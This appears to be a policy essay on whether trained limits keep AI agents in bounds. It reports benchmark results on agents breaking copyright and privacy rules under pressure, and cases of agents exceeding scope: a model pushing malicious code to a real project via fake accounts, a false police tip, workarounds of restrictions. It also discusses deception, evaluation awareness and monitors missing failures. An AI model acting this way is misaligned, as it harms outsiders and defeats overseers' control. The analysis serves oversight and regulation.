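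An AI agent in an office meets these conditions for some acts. A payment system can cap its spending, an email server can limit how many messages the agent sends, and a database can block permanent deletions. People can set these limits without foreseeing the specific harm they might prevent. The landlord whose agent switched off the pavement heating, for example, could have given it access only to the boilers without anticipating ice.

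The first condition fails when a harmful act looks like a permitted one. The logistics company's agent rejected job applicants by sending ordinary emails, and no numerical measure of an email would show that its sender had made a hiring decision.

The second condition is hard to guarantee for a capable agent on a general-purpose computer. A broker's orders reach an exchange through a few connections, and the broker can put a check on each. OpenAI meant to keep its agents offline during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, but the agents reached the internet.

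Stopping an agent that writes reports is usually safe, but stopping one halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system may not be. Deployers would therefore need to plan how each task can be interrupted.

The limits in these older fields also came from experience. The SEC adopted the market access rule six months after the flash crash, and grid engineers have studied faults for over a century. Both were setting limits on the same few activities throughout. A general agent may do something next month that no agent has done before, so its deployer has no comparable record of accidents.

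One response is to restrict the agent until the three conditions hold. A shop could let it issue refunds of up to $50 and give it no other access. An inspector could test that arrangement as a regulator tests a car on a particular kind of road, and the certificate would cover only that use of the model. But the shop would give up most of what made a general-purpose agent attractive. Its managers would also be under pressure to add another permission whenever the agent could not finish a job, and each addition would need a new test.

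Even when an agent has wide access, hard limits can contain losses of money and data, but they cannot make it honest with a customer or stop it from favouring one job applicant over another. How it behaves in these cases depends on the model's dispositions, unless a person or another AI system checks the content of its work.

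## Do AI systems keep to the limits they are trained to respect?

Trained limits matter most when breaking a rule would help an agent finish its job. Routine work is a poor test of these limits because it rarely gives the agent a reason to break them. Researchers therefore design tasks in which the lawful route is slower or less obvious than the unlawful one.

### Choosing a picture

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) used a mild version of this conflict. An agent had to choose a picture for a company's web page, a T-shirt or an investor presentation. The researchers collected 200 photographs in pairs that looked much alike. Half came from the US National Park Service and were free for anyone to use. The rest came from a commercial picture library and were under copyright. The agent could check a picture's copyright status by reading the information stored with it, and could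 always finish the task lawfully.

Each model received four kinds of instruction. One did not mention copyright, one asked the agent to respect it, one was urgent, and one was urgent and added that the agent should not worry about licences. The researchers also gave the tasks to 176 people. These are the shares of tasks in which the agent or person chose a copyrighted picture, averaged over the three kinds of task:

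| | Neutral | Respect copyright | Urgent | Urgent, ignore licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 12% | 41% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 10% | 42% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 43% | 26% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42% | 15% | 44% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 16% | 45% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 17% | 47% | 37% |
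| Llama 4 Maverick | 45% | 19% | 48% | 52% |
| Qwen3-VL | 47% | 21% | 50% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 49% | 23% | 53% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

Picking one photograph at random would yield a copyrighted one half the time, so the models did only a little better than chance unless the instruction mentioned copyright. Telling the models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to ignore licences made them more careful than a neutral request did, perhaps because mentioning licences reminded them to check. The same instruction made the last four models in the table, whose weights anyone can download, less careful.

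Hui and colleagues read the records of 100 violations. In about 45, the agent had never looked at the copyright information. In about 25, it had looked but used the picture anyway, either because it assumed the user had already bought the rights or because it lost track of which pictures it had ruled out. The agent recognised the legal risk and put the user's wishes first in only about 10. Most of the violations were careless, and a simple hard limit, such as rejecting any picture whose licence the agent had not checked, could prevent some of them.

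The assumption about rights is plausible, since picture libraries sell licences and an employer may well have bought one. The comparison with people is also rough, because only about 15 people saw each combination of task and instruction, and the 2% in the table probably represents one person. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### When the chief executive is in a hurry

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAC-Bench, a benchmark that puts AI agents under more pressure. Its 847 rules come from sources such as EU and Chinese data protection law, the AI Act and common security standards. AI agents turned these rules into 4,128 scenarios, each with simulated databases and files. For example, an agent might have to produce a salary report that a simulated chief executive demands immediately. The quickest way might be to export the whole staff database,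 but privacy rules allow the agent to take only the data it needs.

The benchmark records every action, because a finished report looks the same whether or not the agent skipped a privacy check on the way. The compliance score falls with the share of applicable rules that the agent broke, and serious rules count for more. Under combined pressure from authority and urgency, the results were:

| Model | Tasks completed | Compliance |
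|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 91% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 | 95% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94% | 32% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 | 97% | 28% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 22% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 82% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 18% |

Ignorance of the rules does not explain these scores, because six of the models also did the tasks without pressure and their compliance was between 94% and 99%. An appeal to authority alone lowered compliance by an average of 49 percentage points, and GPT-5's fell from 99% to 40%.

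For Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newer model completed more tasks than the older one but broke more rules. In Copyright-Bench, however, OpenAI's newer models complied better than GPT-4o. Greater ability does not seem to consistently improve or worsen compliance.

How a developer arranges the agents also strongly affects compliance. GPT-4o's compliance was 39% in a hierarchy of agents that passed work to one another, but 72% as a single agent that wrote out its reasoning before each step. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each agent in the hierarchy dealt with its own part of the job and none kept track of the whole policy. A deployer may therefore learn little from a provider's tests of a model about an agent that another firm has built on it.

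The exact percentages may be somewhat unreliable. AI agents wrote the scenarios, translated legal texts into rules that a machine can check, and built the simulated offices, and each step could have introduced errors. Some of the rules are also company policies, which a real chief executive may be entitled to waive. The large drop from calm to pressured conditions is more informative than any single score.

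### The July test that reached a real person

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. The agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 10 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer never accepted the code, and UK AISI found no real-world harm.

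The test conditions made this more likely. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models had not been told to avoid the internet. UK AISI accepted that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

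Most runs with Mythos 5 stayed within the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. According to Bot Mutiny, the company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

Mythos 5 described its targets as "personas", as if someone had made them up for the exercise. If it had simply misunderstood the situation, better information should have stopped it.

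### What changed when the model had the facts

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at UK AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. An agent on a long job works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. When Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, the researchers added to its summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the agent continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

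After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task instead of answering questions, it kept attacking, including in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section with the words DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An explicit ban worked in 22 of 25 runs, while 16 facts that should have led to the same conclusion worked in none. This is a particular problem for trained limits, because they are supposed to let an agent apply a general rule, such as "do not harm outsiders", to facts that nobody listed in advance.

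Many of the model's reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional were poor. In 90% of its answers on this question, it cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as many real programmers do. In about a third, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the only route it had found must be part of the exercise. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified supported the conclusion that let the agent carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They doubt that lack of ability explains it, because less capable Claude models made fewer such arguments.

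Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. In the main comparison, six of seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends somewhat on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

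### Whether newer models are better

The same team ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the July incident was a fluke. They counted how often an agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside its task and, when an agent did not, looked for the main reason.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
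| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacks that looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same dispositions might carry them out.

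The later Claude models may have improved because they have better limits or because they are better at recognising a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation matters more. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might behave better with real targets, because in 89% of runs it wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated.

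Anthropic's own simulations also showed an improvement, but a smaller one. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. The two organisations counted different acts in different scenarios, so both results can be right. But a regulator who asked how often Mythos 5.1 breaks its limits could be given a figure of either 30% or 0.3%.

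Progress on one limit does not guarantee progress on others. In UK AISI's scenarios, Opus 5.5 kept to its task more reliably than the other Claude models tested. But it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison of agents, according to the *System Card* (2026), the report Anthropic released with the model. Anthropic ran that comparison without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

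Tests before release gave little warning about Mythos 5. In the model's system card, Anthropic rated its alignment as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, which attempted far fewer attacks in UK AISI's scenarios. (Opus 4.8's measured rate was 8%, but the true rate may be higher because many of its runs ended early.) In June, Anthropic (2026) described the risk from misalignment as "very low". By 1 September it had raised this to "low", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to the recent incidents.

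### A false tip to the police

The other evidence from 2026 is *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October. It describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

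In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the submission "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

The delay points to a practical difference between hard limits and trained ones. A payment system that blocks an order can record the attempt, but when a trained limit fails, somebody has to find the act among millions of ordinary ones that look like it. Few hard limits would have helped here, short of keeping the agent off the site, because a form for tips has to accept whatever people write.

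Serious cases seem to be rare, since Anthropic's earlier scan of its transcripts found few. Anthropic says that in all four of those break-ins, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. However, a scan can miss cases it isn't able to recognise. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's usual monitor would probably have missed one of the break-ins, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

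### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had promised stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's lifecycle.

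This is probably the best public example of a company giving up a planned release because alignment tests found the kind of problem they were meant to find. Critics who think companies always yield to commercial pressure should take it seriously.

Good test results are much weaker evidence about what the tests miss. To judge that, outsiders would need to know the pass mark, how earlier models scored, and how those models later behaved. Mythos 5 passed its developer's checks the month before it attacked a stranger's software project. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If OpenAI retrained the model until it did well on the tests, outsiders would also want to know whether the deception had gone or only become harder to detect.

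### Why knowing a rule is not enough

The mismatch between what models answer and what they do has several possible causes, and nobody has yet established how much each contributes.

A direct question, such as whether an attack would harm a real person, draws an AI system's attention to the relevant rule. During a long task, there may be no such prompt, and the agent has to raise the question itself. The agents that never looked at the copyright information failed at this first step.

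Training may also reward mistakes that raise a model's score. Suppose a developer trains the mattress shop's sales agent on thousands of practice tasks and scores it by sales. In some attempts the agent wrongly concludes that an "Only 3 left!" banner is acceptable, and in others it correctly decides that the banner is misleading. The attempts that use the banner sell more, so training makes the mistaken reasoning more likely, although nobody wanted to teach the agent to deceive. The same model could still explain consumer law correctly, because its training on direct questions rewarded correct answers. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with Mythos 5, but they had no access to its training and call their evidence indirect.

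The model's judgement also seems to get worse as it works. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every step of the replay, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence had not changed.

One possible remedy is to put the question to a separate copy of the model that has the facts but has not been working on the task, and to block the act if the copy objects. This would make the model's better judgement work more like a hard limit. But it would not have been enough in July, because Mythos 5 often answered the question wrongly too when it lacked the added information.

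### What a regulator could ask for

Models comply with most rules in calm conditions, the newest Claude models almost never attacked in UK AISI's scenarios, and a bad result stopped a release. Trained limits probably prevent a great deal of harm every day. But all of the evidence comes from situations that people tested or happened to notice, and no current method shows that a limit will hold in other situations. METR had similar doubts about Anthropic's risk report.

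Even a perfect score proves less than it appears to. If an agent has no failures in *n* independent tests, a common rule of thumb gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / *n*

UK AISI ran Opus 5.5 through its scenarios 300 times without an attempted attack, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an agent that faced 10,000 similar situations a year might attempt an attack in 100 of them. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without an attempted attack. These estimates are somewhat optimistic, because the 300 runs repeated 100 scenarios three times each, and because the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use.

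A regulator could therefore ask the provider which limit it relies on, how often the model broke that limit in tests, and under what pressure, instead of accepting a general assurance that the model is aligned. The deployer would repeat the tests on the complete agent, since the same model can behave very differently in another setup. Outsiders should write some of the test scenarios so that the provider cannot train the model on them. The law may have to guarantee outsiders' access, because eWeek reports that Anthropic withheld its latest model from British testing before release.

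The regulator should also ask how much the results depend on the model recognising a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, reviewers found signs inside the model that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody knows how far to discount a good result.

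Any trained limit may fail, so the regulator would want to know whether other safeguards would then prevent harm. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether different safety techniques fail independently or share the same weaknesses. Suppose a trained limit fails in 1% of risky situations and a monitor misses 10% of those failures. If the two are independent, harm gets through in 0.1% of risky situations. If the reasoning that misleads the agent also misleads the monitor, the figure could be close to 1%, and the monitor would add almost no protection. A monitor that never reads the agent's explanations, or a cap that involves no model, is more likely to fail independently of the trained limit.

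Approval could also be gradual. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier Anthropic model appeared only after staff had begun using it. It recommends relying less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. For example, an agent might start by handling refunds for one shop and get wider access only after months with no recorded violations.

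Deployers could make those records more informative by placing harmless decoys in real work, such as a file of customer data that the agent has no reason to open and that triggers an alarm if opened. A test is harder for a model to detect during an ordinary job. Models may eventually learn to treat every such file as a possible decoy, but if they then left the files alone, they would still be behaving largely as deployers want.
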